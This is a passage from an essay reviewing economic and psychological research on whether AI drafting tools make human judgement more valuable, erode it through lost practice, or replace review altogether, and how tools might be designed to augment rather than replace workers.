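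Another argument for the same conclusion doesn't need this assumption. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, consider jobs in which the quality of each task affects the value of the others. The name comes from the economist Michael Kremer's model, in which one badly done task reduces the value of the whole effort. Suppose an adviser has eight hours to divide between writing and deciding what to recommend, the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the service is the two multiplied together. Four hours on each gives 4 × 4 = 16. If a tool writes to a quality of 4, the adviser can spend all eight hours on the recommendation, and the value doubles to 32. If the tool writes only to a quality of 1.5, relying on it lowers the value to 12, so the adviser should keep writing.

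Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when a firm automates part of a job, because automation raises the value of the remaining tasks. This supports the view that judgement becomes more central, provided that the remaining tasks require judgement. An adviser whose letters AI drafts would also have to spend the time saved on the recommendation. If the firm doubles the adviser's clients instead, it may produce more letters without improving its advice.

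### When the tool suggests the improvements

The example of the worker making repeated improvements holds γ fixed, so the worker notices as many opportunities with the tool as without it. This assumption suits design software, which doesn't usually show a designer that the product needs a different shape, but not a drafting tool, because an adviser can ask one what the letter is missing.

Agrawal and colleagues accept that generative AI supplies some judgement, but they leave this out of their equations. In both their simple and general models, the tool changes only the chance that an improvement succeeds and the cost of making it. They note in a footnote that a tool might improve opportunity judgement directly, in which case people could put in more effort overall, but they don't develop this case.

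The effect on workers depends on how far the tool's suggestions overlap with what they would have noticed anyway. Suppose again that M is 2 with the tool, so the two workers are worth 2 and 8. If the tool catches half of the opportunities that each worker misses, γ rises from 0.5 to 0.75 for one and from 0.8 to 0.9 for the other. They are then worth 6 and 18, and the gap between them has doubled again. But if the tool catches 80% of opportunities, including all those that either worker would have found, both are worth 8, and a firm has no reason to pay more for better opportunity judgement.

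The model therefore supports the claim that tools make judgement more valuable, but only if people notice things the tools miss. Agrawal and colleagues assume that people do, and this assumption becomes less plausible as the tools get better at suggesting what to do.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) object to the bicycle model, arguing that AI agents are acquiring the judgement that the model reserves for people. In their own model, two costs determine what happens to a task: the cost of automating it, which falls with computing power, and the cost of verifying the result, which depends on limited human time and experience. Firms can automate safely when both costs are low. When automation is cheap but verification is too expensive, firms can still profit from using unchecked output, while others bear part of the losses. The paper concludes that people's ability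 to verify results becomes the scarce resource, and that firms should have people set the goals and vouch for the results while machines do the work in between.

This leaves people central in a different role. The adviser in the bicycle model is valuable for thinking of the new will, while the adviser in Catalini and colleagues' model is valuable for telling whether an agent's advice about the will is right and for being liable if it isn't. Their argument depends on verification staying expensive, and it is a theory about where the economy is going rather than a measurement of its current state.

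### Cheap judgement and cheap checking

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, goes further and argues that judgement itself is no longer scarce. An AI system that ranks job applicants, writes a peer review or drafts a legal brief produces something that looks like competent judgement at almost no cost. Lovén thinks the scarce things are now verified claims, legitimacy, a reliable record of who or what produced a document, and a community's willingness to accept machine decisions.

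One can defend Agrawal and colleagues by saying that such a review isn't judgement. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) points out that, in their terms, it is a prediction of what a competent judge would conclude. Their definition then holds, but wages for judgement may still fall. If clients can't tell a considered recommendation from a plausible imitation, the imitation may lower the price of both, even though the considered one is worth more.

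Checking could become cheap as well. Hill (2026) considers this possibility in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, prompted by Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI sells for making quick yes-or-no decisions and assigning scores inside other software. Hill suggests that organisations might then evaluate far more, such as every transaction instead of one in ten, or a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. But somebody would still have to decide which criteria matter and whether the results justify committing the organisation. Extra machine checks may also add less than they appear to, because they share blind spots. Hill cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading AI models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

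Hill's article contains no new data, and the hypothesis could fail if preparing evidence and handling exceptions cost more than the checks save. But Hill does identify deciding what counts as a good result as a kind of judgement that cheaper evaluation wouldn't supply. Other writers see similar shortages. Hill reports that Cao and colleagues describe a "discernment gap", in which firms produce more plausible work than they can evaluate, and that West and Cosimano expect accountable decisions under uncertainty to become scarcer as prediction gets cheaper.

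Even if judgement becomes more valuable, people may apply it to a smaller share of the work. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives an example in which software can check 20% of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If AI drafting doubles the output and people have no more time to check it, the share falls to 40%. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, describe a related problem in product development, where AI greatly increases the number of ideas. Overloaded evaluators use shortcuts that count against unusual ideas, and fluent writing can make a weak idea score well.

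Gan also looked for signs that employers already favour judgement. Gan used AI models to score 19,265 task descriptions from O*NET, a US database of occupations, by how much each task involved producing something rather than evaluating it. White-collar occupations with more production work have had slower employment growth in every period since 2012. But the pattern didn't change after 2022, when generative AI arrived, and it mostly reflects differences between broad families of occupations. These results fit a long shift towards evaluative work, but they are little evidence that AI caused it.

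### Whether judgement survives without practice

In the bicycle model, judgement is a fixed trait, so nothing the worker does can change γ, α or s. Learning appears only in a footnote about when to adopt a tool: if a worker gets better at noticing opportunities during the early rounds, it may be best to start using the tool later. The model therefore can't be used to answer the objection that people acquire judgement by doing the work that the tool takes over.

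Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, build a model in which skill does change. If u is the share of work a person does with AI and S is their skill, their output is

(1 − u)S + (a + bS − cu)u.

Here a is what the tool contributes regardless of who uses it, b is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill, and c makes each further use less productive. Skill grows with unaided work and fades with AI use. It eventually settles at (1 − u) times the person's potential, where u is the share of work done with AI, so an analyst who uses AI for half their work ends up with half the skill they could have had.

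If b is greater than 1, the tool complements skill, as in the view that judgement becomes more central, but skill still declines. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, with b = 1.3, a manager who expects to stay three years has a worker use AI for 26% of their work, and the worker's skill settles at about 75% of its potential. A worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14% and keep 86%. By their formula, the manager's choice raises output by nearly a quarter at first but eventually leaves it about 6% below that of somebody who never used AI. If b is less than 1, experienced workers may keep all their skill while beginners lose theirs entirely. These results depend on assumed rates of learning and forgetting, but they show that a tool can complement judgement today and still reduce it later.

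Caosun and Aral represent a worker's skill as a single number, so writing, noticing opportunities and choosing the right action all decline together. That may be too pessimistic. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) distinguishes knowing what one wants from being able to tell whether work is good, and argues that only the second clearly depends on practice. An adviser who hasn't written a letter for years may still know that a client hates debt but be slower to see that a paragraph gets the tax rules wrong.

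People might also practise in other ways. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) treats the ability to check work as depending on how much of that ability people retain and how much they gain from new practice and training. Simulations or independent diagnosis could replace some of the routine work people used to learn from, if these teach the same things. However, practising takes time that people could otherwise spend using the faster tool.

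Gan points out that any loss would take years to show. A firm that stops hiring juniors today still has its experienced staff, and runs short only when those juniors would have become senior. Gan describes this prediction as untested. For now, experienced reviewers would be scarce and well paid whether or not anyone was learning to replace them.

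## The view that drafting assistance makes judgement less central

Critics who expect drafting tools to make human judgement less central make two arguments. The erosion argument is that people build judgement by doing the work that the tool now does, so they will have less of it. For example, an adviser who hasn't written letters for five years may miss a repayment charge. The takeover argument is that AI will judge as well as draft, so firms will stop asking people to review its work. An adviser whose firm sends letters without human review may have excellent judgement but no occasion to use it.

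Erosion is compatible with the economists' view that cheap drafting makes judgement more valuable, because judgement could be both in demand and in short supply. In *How Do Workers Develop Good Judgment in the AI Era?*, Duncan (2026) presents it as a paradox that AI increases the need for judgement while reducing the experience through which people used to acquire it. Takeover contradicts the economists' view, because employers would no longer need people to judge the work.

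### The operator who only watches

The argument that assistance erodes skill comes from factories. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considered operators whose industrial process now ran automatically, leaving them to watch it and, if something went wrong, to call a more experienced colleague or take over. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to find the fault. In studies that Bainbridge cited, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. Because operators of automated systems have to step in only when something unusual happens, Bainbridge thought they needed more training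 than before.

Later research suggests that the skills a reviewer needs fade faster than manual ones. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Arthur and colleagues found in 1998 that unused cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation could still handle the controls fairly well, but were worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Deciding what to do next is close to payoff judgement.

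A dial also usually shows when a process is failing, but nothing similar shows that a letter is missing a charge. Moving from doing work to monitoring it can be hard even for people who know it well. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) cites a study of stock exchange traders who switched from making trades to monitoring them. They couldn't follow the trades in real time, so they watched in less detail and missed more of them.

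Bainbridge's operators had learned to run the process by hand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to "never-skilling", in which people who start out with AI agents never learn to do the work themselves.

### What writing does for the writer

The economist Johan Fourie applies this reasoning to writing in *Writing Is Not Thinking* (2026). He argues that writing produces a manuscript now and also part of the judgement the author will have next year. AI can improve the manuscript while reducing the later judgement, and the effect depends on which part of the writing the author hands over.

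Fourie distinguishes putting known content into sentences from putting a problem into words for the first time. The adviser who types "pay off the mortgage, the reasons, keep it friendly" hands over only the sentences. An adviser who pastes in the client's file and asks for a letter hands over the framing too, and never has to work out what the problem is. In Fourie's model, judgement J changes from one period to the next according to

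next J = (1 − δ)J + L(g, r, v, f),

where δ (delta) is the share that a person loses through disuse and L is what practice puts back. Practice consists of generating one's own account (g), revising it (r), verifying it against sources (v) and getting feedback from other people (f).

Suppose, using invented figures, that an adviser's judgement starts at 100, fades by a tenth each year, and regains 10 points a year through practice. It stays at 100. If an AI tool frames every case, and practice then restores only 6 points a year, judgement falls to 96 after one year, to about 84 after five, and eventually to 60. If the tool instead criticises drafts the adviser has written, and the added revision and feedback raise the yearly gain to 12 points, judgement rises towards 120. In the first case, the adviser's letters could be improving while judgement declined, so neither the firm nor the adviser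 would have much reason to notice the decline.

How much an author's later judgement matters depends on who is deciding. Fourie values a piece of writing as the quality of the manuscript plus the author's later judgement multiplied by a weight, ω. An editor considering a single submission can set ω near zero, but a university teaching first-year students can't. A firm that expects its advisers to leave within three years also has reason to set ω low, as the manager does in Caosun and Aral's model.

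Some evidence that this kind of practice teaches people something long predates generative AI. Fourie cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people who produced material themselves remembered it better than people who read it, by about 0.40 SD. In another, of 56 school experiments, writing about a subject improved learning by about 0.30 SD. But most of the 86 studies tested memory for simple verbal material, and Fourie acknowledges that the step from better recall to better judgement is an inference.

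A draft may also influence judgement while the person is using it. Fourie imagines a historian with two possible explanations for the documents in an archive, one familiar from the literature and another that accounts for an awkward document. If she asks for a draft before stating the problem herself, she will probably get a fluent version of the familiar explanation and then spend her time improving it. Fourie predicts that authors in this position stay too close to the first draft and stop too soon, but nobody has tested the prediction on scholars. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), who gave 2,582 people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a public question. Their stated opinions ended up about 0.4 points closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. Most thought its suggestions were balanced,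 and warning them made no measurable difference. The effect was small and concerned political opinions, but these people wrote the text themselves and still didn't notice the influence.

Fourie's distinction between wording and framing is open to challenge. The economist Deirdre McCloskey argued in 1985 that writers discover the details of an argument, and often its flaws, only by writing it out. If so, a writer who hands over the wording also hands over some of the framing. Fourie partly accepts this, and thinks wording and framing are easiest to separate in a routine description and hardest in an original argument from uncertain evidence. On that view, a writer could safely delegate a letter confirming a client's new interest rate, but not one explaining an unusual recommendation.

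### Managers under time pressure

In Fourie's account, people lose judgement by writing less. Dirk Lindebaum, Natarajan Balasubramanian, Mehreen Ashraf and Patrick Haack propose a model in the *Academy of Management Review* in which managers lose it partly by talking to fewer people. They focus on "phronesis", the practical wisdom that people acquire from experience, reflection and dealing with others. Lindebaum told Dunham (2026), in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*, that the loss is most likely when a manager asks a chatbot instead of colleagues for ideas, or asks it to solve a problem instead of talking to the people involved. In both cases the manager gets an answer but learns nothing first-hand about the situation. For example, an adviser who asks a tool to write about an inheritance might skip a phone call in which the client would have mentioned a second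 marriage.

Time pressure starts this process in the model, because a quick answer is most tempting when a deadline is close. The researchers call the gradual result "epistemic de-skilling". They expect the opposite, "epistemic up-skilling", when managers know they will have to justify their decisions. According to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully*, the up-skilling comes from the gaps in what AI can explain. Managers who have to defend a decision must fill those gaps, which makes them think harder about the decision than they otherwise would.

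Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* that the model is theoretical and still needs testing. The closest evidence Nordqvist cites is a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. The data are self-reported and don't show whether the confidence or the drop in critical thinking came first.

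Time pressure and accountability can also occur together. Pete Dusché, a leadership consultant whom Dunham interviewed, warns against treating them as opposite ends of one scale. An adviser with eight letters to send by five o'clock may have to answer for every one. The case of the reprimanded patent attorney shows that accountability is not always enough, either. Being answerable if somebody finds a mistake is a weaker incentive than having to explain one's reasoning to a colleague before anything goes out, and in Lindebaum and colleagues' account, explaining is what makes people think.

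### The person, the firm and the person with the tool

An employer that looks only at finished letters can't tell whether its staff's judgement has eroded. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) ask whether an organisation's teams would work as well as they did before adopting AI if their AI assistant stopped for a week. To answer that, they separate three things that people tend to measure together.

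Individual capability covers knowledge, judgement and the ability to spot an error without a prompt. Organisational capability includes shared knowledge and routines, and whether these survive when staff leave. The combined capability of people and AI includes the quality of their joint output and whether they recognise when the system is failing. The adviser's firm could be gaining combined capability while losing individual capability.

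An organisation may also keep knowledge that its members have lost. Riva and colleagues think it matters less whether knowledge sits in people or in documents than whether the organisation can access, control, verify and pass it on. A firm with a good checklist of mortgage charges doesn't need every adviser to remember them, although somebody has to understand mortgages well enough to revise the checklist when lenders change their terms. *When Does AI Augment Work?* recommends that organisations give workers enough substantial review work, and enough experience of AI failures, to keep their checking skills current.

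Experiments on unaided performance have found losses in some settings and gains in others. The erosion argument is about effects over years, but Riva and colleagues note that most of this evidence covers individuals over minutes to weeks, and that researchers have largely inferred the effects on organisations.

### How accurate advice could shrink shared knowledge

AI assistance might also erode the judgement of people who never use it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a society in which good AI advice gives each person less reason to learn, until the knowledge everybody shares is depleted.

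A good decision in their model needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is the same for everyone, such as how mortgages, taxes and markets work. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as how much risk this client can bear. Knowing the client without understanding mortgages is worth nothing. In a simple version, the chance of a good decision is

G(X) × G(Y),

where X is the precision of general knowledge, Y is the precision of context-specific knowledge, and G turns precision into the chance that a person's estimate is close enough. G rises more slowly as precision increases, so extra precision is worth less to somebody who already has plenty. Y is the sum of what the person knows to begin with, what they learn by their own effort, and what the AI tells them.

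People who work to understand their own case also learn something general. An adviser who reads up on mortgages for one client produces a little knowledge that could help other advisers. Each person's contribution is too small to benefit them noticeably, so they ignore it when deciding how much effort to make. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer gains mainly from fixing the bug, while posting a clear explanation on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, would mostly help others.

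General knowledge also goes out of date, as new financial products or diseases appear. Its precision in the next round is given by

1 / next X = 1 / (X + everyone's effort) + drift,

so X falls unless people keep learning.

The table gives the chance of a good decision in an example with invented figures. In the example, X is 4, people start out knowing their own case with a precision of 0.25, effort adds 2 to that precision, and an accurate AI tool adds 4.

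| | Without effort to learn | With effort to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Strong general knowledge, no tool | 37% | 83% |
| Strong general knowledge, accurate tool | 92% | 94% |
| General knowledge after ten rounds without learning, accurate tool | 72% | 74% |

Suppose each person will make the effort to learn only if it raises their chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Everyone then learns without the tool, because learning adds 46 points, but nobody learns with it, because learning adds less than 3. At first everyone is better off with the tool, because they succeed 92% of the time with no effort, compared with 83% of the time with a lot of effort.

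Now suppose that everyone's learning together adds 1 to X in each round and drift is 0.05. While people learn, X stays at 4. Once they stop, it shrinks every round. After ten rounds, people with the tool succeed 72% of the time, slightly below the 73% left when the 10 points for learning are subtracted from 83%, and their success rate is still falling. Learning would add only about 2 points for any one person, so nobody starts again. This happens even though everyone has behaved sensibly at each step and the tool's advice about individual cases is as accurate as ever.

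Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that if people cut their effort sharply when learning benefits them less, a society can settle at either a high level of general knowledge or none. More accurate AI makes the second outcome more likely, and above a certain accuracy it is the only one possible. People's welfare therefore rises with the tool's accuracy up to a point and then falls. Better ways of pooling what people learn, such as forums and open repositories, always help. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that governments could impose a temporary moratorium on agentic AI until knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

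That would mean deliberately giving people worse advice, which *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) considers politically infeasible. The same paper makes the more basic objection that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to better AI, and the collapse depends on that response. The response may be weak in professions with compulsory training. The Stone Center's summary accepts that in those professions AI would reduce shared knowledge without eliminating it.

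The main version of the model also assumes that AI produces no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension and find that knowledge falls to a positive level instead of zero, as long as what AI generates isn't a perfect substitute for human learning. The better AI becomes at discovery, the less their warning applies. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, so there are no older people to pass on what they know.

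Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies as evidence that the process may have begun. These found less activity on Stack Overflow since ChatGPT appeared, and less reading and writing of the Wikipedia articles that ChatGPT can best replace. But a programmer who gets a standard answer from a chatbot hasn't reduced anyone's knowledge, so the decline matters to the extent that the missing posts would have dealt with new problems. Riva and colleagues regard this kind of erosion as a theoretical possibility that nobody has yet observed in an organisation.

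### What happened with calculators and other earlier tools

People have made similar predictions before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus objects that writing will weaken people's memories and make them seem wise without making them wise. Fourie thinks Thamus was partly right. People had less reason to memorise, but writing let them construct arguments too long to hold in their heads.

Calculators are a better test because researchers measured their effects. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. It also cites an analysis of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which technology users had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment, though healthier people may be more likely to use technology. But people who habitually relied on satellite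 navigation had worse spatial memory, which declined faster over three years.

The calculator studies are good evidence against the idea that handing any step to a machine makes people worse at thinking, but they are weaker evidence about drafting tools. Calculators did the arithmetic and left pupils to decide what to calculate, whereas a drafting tool can supply the reasons as well as the sentences. The studies also took place in classrooms, where a teacher could decide which sums pupils still did by hand, and most offices have nobody in that role.

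Handing over one step can also give people more practice at another. Fourie gives the example of a researcher who needs three hours to write a page of English that a native speaker would finish in one. Her slowness has no bearing on the quality of her evidence, and a tool that removes it leaves her more time for the argument. If she had forty hours, and each new version of the argument took seven hours to write and one to check, she could test five versions. If the tool cut the writing to one hour, she could test twenty, and so would practise judging arguments four times as often.

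However, she might not use the time that way. A 1994 study by Ransdell and Levy, which Fourie cites, found that when word processors made revision easier, writers revised more often, but a larger share of their changes left the meaning unchanged. Advisers who save time on letters may likewise get more clients instead of more time for each one.

### Whether review is a passing stage

The takeover argument, which starts from how quickly AI has caught up with people, would apply even if everyone kept their skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that where AI has overtaken experts on well-defined tasks, it has repeatedly gone from far below them to above them in only one or two years. In July 2026 the paper still listed reasoning about unfamiliar problems as a human advantage, partly because leading systems had scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of new puzzles, when the test came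 out in 2025. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Graders have also come to prefer AI output to experts' in some professional tasks.

Good scores on puzzles with checkable answers don't establish that AI can choose between two defensible recommendations. The right advice about an inheritance, for example, depends partly on what the client wants. But firms could drop review without AI becoming a better judge than people, since in Lijo's model checking stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough. An adviser may still be better than AI at judging the few bad letters.

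Firms may also gain more by redesigning work so that there is no draft to review. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, describe three stages. In augmentation, AI speeds up single tasks such as drafting emails, while people still decide the order of work, exercise judgement and bear responsibility. In automation, firms hand whole routine tasks to AI but keep the old forms, queues, approvals and meetings. In reconstruction, they rebuild the process around what AI does well, so that some steps disappear and others become rules that a machine enforces and a person can audit.

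They argue for the last stage on the grounds that drafting is rarely what delays work. Suppose a client waits ten working days for advice, mostly while the letter sits in a queue for approval. A tool that cuts the writing from an hour to twenty minutes shortens the wait by forty minutes. In a rebuilt process, software might check every client's mortgage each night, apply the firm's rule about repayment charges, and contact only the clients who would gain from a change. Rothschild and colleagues compare this with factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors, where productivity rose only modestly until the owners rearranged the factories to suit electricity.

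They list four obstacles: unsettled questions of trust and liability, data that machines can't use reliably, systems designed for people to read and click through, and managers who find it safer to improve an existing process than to replace it. They expect competition to overcome the last, because a new firm without old systems will eventually show that the rebuilt process works. Their essay contains illustrations but no new data, and all eight authors work for Microsoft, which sells the tools. Law may slow the change too. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, though most office drafting falls outside that category.

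Rothschild and colleagues still see a role for human judgement. In software development, where they see the earliest signs of reconstruction, they describe people moving to formulating problems, guiding the design and editing the result. Their argument supports the claim that people will stop reviewing each draft, but it doesn't show that machines will decide what is worth doing. In the rebuilt advice firm, somebody still has to choose the rule about repayment charges. One person could do that for ten thousand clients, so judgement would become more important in that job and largely vanish from the jobs of the advisers who used to write the letters.

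Skill erosion would do the most harm if firms stopped at the automation stage, where AI does the routine work and people handle the exceptions, much as Bainbridge's operators did. Rothschild and colleagues call this stage transitional, but a firm could remain there for years, and its reviewers would lose practice while it still depended on them. A firm that moved on quickly would need fewer reviewers, but it would still have to find people who understood mortgages well enough to write the rules, and until now people have mostly learned this by advising clients.

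## The view that it depends on what is built, and the objection that the distinction fails

The economists who expect judgement to gain value and the critics who expect it to fade mostly treat the design of the tools as fixed. Other economists argue that developers could build drafting tools that either take over an adviser's work or extend it, and that developers currently have too many reasons to aim for replacement. Opponents reply that nobody can sort tools this way, because a tool that replaces one worker helps another.

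### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that this ambition has steered research towards machines that copy what people already do. Such machines are substitutes for workers, so an employer can pay less for the copied skill or do without it. When a machine is instead a complement, meaning that it lets a worker do something new, the employer still needs the worker, who can therefore insist on a share of the gains.

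If machines copied human work so well that they did all of it, society could in principle share the proceeds. But people whose work was no longer needed would have no leverage if the machines' owners stopped sharing. They might also be unable to vote their way out of this trap, because wealth tends to bring political power.

Part of this argument applies to drafting. An experienced adviser's knowledge of how to explain a mortgage is in their head, so the firm can't own or transfer it. If the firm trains a tool on the adviser's old letters, it can use much of that knowledge without the adviser. Economists who study contracts have found that whoever controls something essential to a business gets a say in its decisions as well as an income from it. Here, that control would pass from the adviser to the firm.

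Brynjolfsson also thinks that copying people is a poor use of the technology. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, from herding sheep to bloodletting, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but their health would have been much worse than ours, because most of the value created since then has come from goods and services they didn't have. By the same reasoning, a tool that writes the adviser's usual letters for free gives clients only what they had before, at a lower price.

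Brynjolfsson says three groups nevertheless favour automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible. Managers can swap a machine into a single task without reorganising anything, and wages are usually their largest cost. Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson's main evidence that augmentation is worth more is historical, such as a more than tenfold rise in median wages since 1820. That shows that machines and wages can rise together for a long time, but not that anyone had to steer inventors towards the right machines.

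### Five kinds of technology

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson define a technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In their account, expertise commands high pay only if somebody needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the US crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, mainly because almost anybody can learn to be a crossing guard within three days.

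Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds. Labour-augmenting technology makes workers better at tasks they already do, as when an electrician replaces a hand-operated cable stripper with an electric one. Capital-augmenting technology improves a machine that workers already use, as when the electric stripper is made lighter and faster. Neither is sure to raise pay, because prices may fall. Suppose an adviser charges 100 for a letter and writes four a day, earning 400. A tool that lets the adviser write eight raises daily earnings to 480 if competition brings the price down to 60, but cuts them to 320 if it brings the price down to 40.

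Technology that automates a task, such as a robot that installs cables, makes the expertise behind that task worth less. How much this hurts workers depends on the task. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but in 2023 they went on strike partly over AI, which threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for.

Expertise-levelling technology lets less expert workers do what only experts could do before. With a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen through the skin, a medical technician can do in seconds a job that used to require someone to draw the blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician gains, while the others face new competition.

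New-task-creating technology produces work that nobody did before. Computer networks and fibre-optic cables, for example, gave electricians complicated systems to plan and maintain. Acemoglu and colleagues call only this kind "unambiguously pro-worker", because it creates demand for expertise without undercutting anyone who already has it. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in specialities that didn't exist in 1940.

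They accept that even this verdict needs qualifying. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but the skills were easy to learn and the pay was low. New work may also go to people other than those who were displaced. Since 1980 automation has mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work has been in professional and managerial jobs. And a later tool that helps beginners learn a once-new task will create competition for the people who learned it first.

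A drafting tool could belong to any of the five kinds. These versions for the adviser's firm are invented.

| Kind | What the drafting tool does | Value of the adviser's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Completes sentences as the adviser types the usual letters | Rises or falls, depending on the price of letters |
| Capital-augmenting | Does the same in a new version that is faster and makes fewer slips | Rises or falls, depending on the price of letters |
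| Automating | Reads the client's file, chooses a recommendation and sends the letter | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Helps a junior write letters that only a senior adviser could write before | Rises for the junior, may fall for the senior |
| New-task-creating | Works out each client's finances under dozens of possible futures, for a yearly discussion that no firm offered before | Rises, if interpreting the results takes skill that few people have |

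The same language model could run all five versions. They differ in who uses the tool, what it needs from that person and whether it can send work out without them. The developer makes some of these choices and the employer makes others. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that advises cleaners with disabilities on how to do each job, and checks the result, with the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same, and that the assistant supports workers' independence while the app gives the company control because their owners intended it. They say they can't predict whether employers will use the cleaners' assistant for monitoring too. If employers do, what is built matters less than who decides how to use it.

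Some real tools are also hard to classify. Since 2021 the US patent office has given its examiners AI search tools that find earlier documents related to an application. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call these tools pro-worker. If examiners use the time saved to make comparisons that weren't feasible before, their judgement becomes more valuable. If they only get through applications faster, the office may need fewer examiners.

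### Why firms might build too few pro-worker tools

Tools that make workers more valuable should be profitable, yet they are scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is because the firms that buy AI and the firms that develop it both have the wrong incentives.

A firm may prefer a less productive technology if it weakens workers' bargaining position. Suppose a team of advisers brings in 100 and is paid 60 because the firm can't manage without them, though they could earn only 40 elsewhere. With an automating tool and less skilled staff, the firm would bring in only 85 but pay 40 for the tool and the staff. Its profit would rise from 40 to 45, but the advisers would lose 20, leaving the firm and the advisers together 15 worse off. These figures are invented, but Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could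 elsewhere.

Developers build what those buyers want, and once they have built a business on automation, they find it easier to sell more of it. Start-ups that hope to sell their products or themselves to the largest AI firms have reason to do the same. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science whose highest goal is a machine that outperforms people at everything. Acemoglu calls it a "replacing humans agenda", according to Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* (2026). Johnson gave MIT Sloan a simpler explanation, that replacing people is "the path of least resistance" and takes little imagination from managers.

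All this would explain a shortage of pro-worker tools, but the evidence that there is one is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues say that no authoritative estimates exist, and they rely on anecdotes. The abstract of the Brookings version says that market failures lead to systematic underinvestment, while the abstract of the working-paper version, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, says only that they "may lead to underinvestment". Acemoglu and colleagues also consider whether such tools are less profitable, or whether firms expect AI to make the tools obsolete within a few years, but they doubt that these reasons fully explain the shortage.

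They propose nine policies. Governments should use their spending on health care and education to favour tools that support staff, hire more AI experts, direct research grants towards human-AI collaboration and run competitions for the best designs. Governments should also tax labour and equipment more equally, enforce competition law, give workers a say in how firms use AI, protect workers whose expertise firms use as training data, and loosen the licensing rules that reserve tasks for certain professions.

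Brynjolfsson would first have researchers replace the Turing test with goals that people and machines can reach only together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) develops this idea by proposing benchmarks that measure how much a model adds to a person's work. Developers compete on benchmarks, so a new one could change what they build without legislation.

### Tools that automate and tools that collaborate

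The five kinds concern the labour market. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) apply the distinction between automation and collaboration from Autor's slides to the person using the tool. A dishwasher or an automatic gearbox is an automation tool, while a chainsaw or a stethoscope is a collaboration tool because the user has to supply the expertise, such as knowing what to listen for with a stethoscope.

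A tool that automates a task has to be more reliable than one that collaborates with its user. People won't put up with a gearbox that occasionally fails to change gear, but a stethoscope is useful even though it misses a lot. Autor and Manyika argue that an automation tool that sometimes fails is also bad at collaboration, because its users, like Bainbridge's operators, have to step in after only watching.

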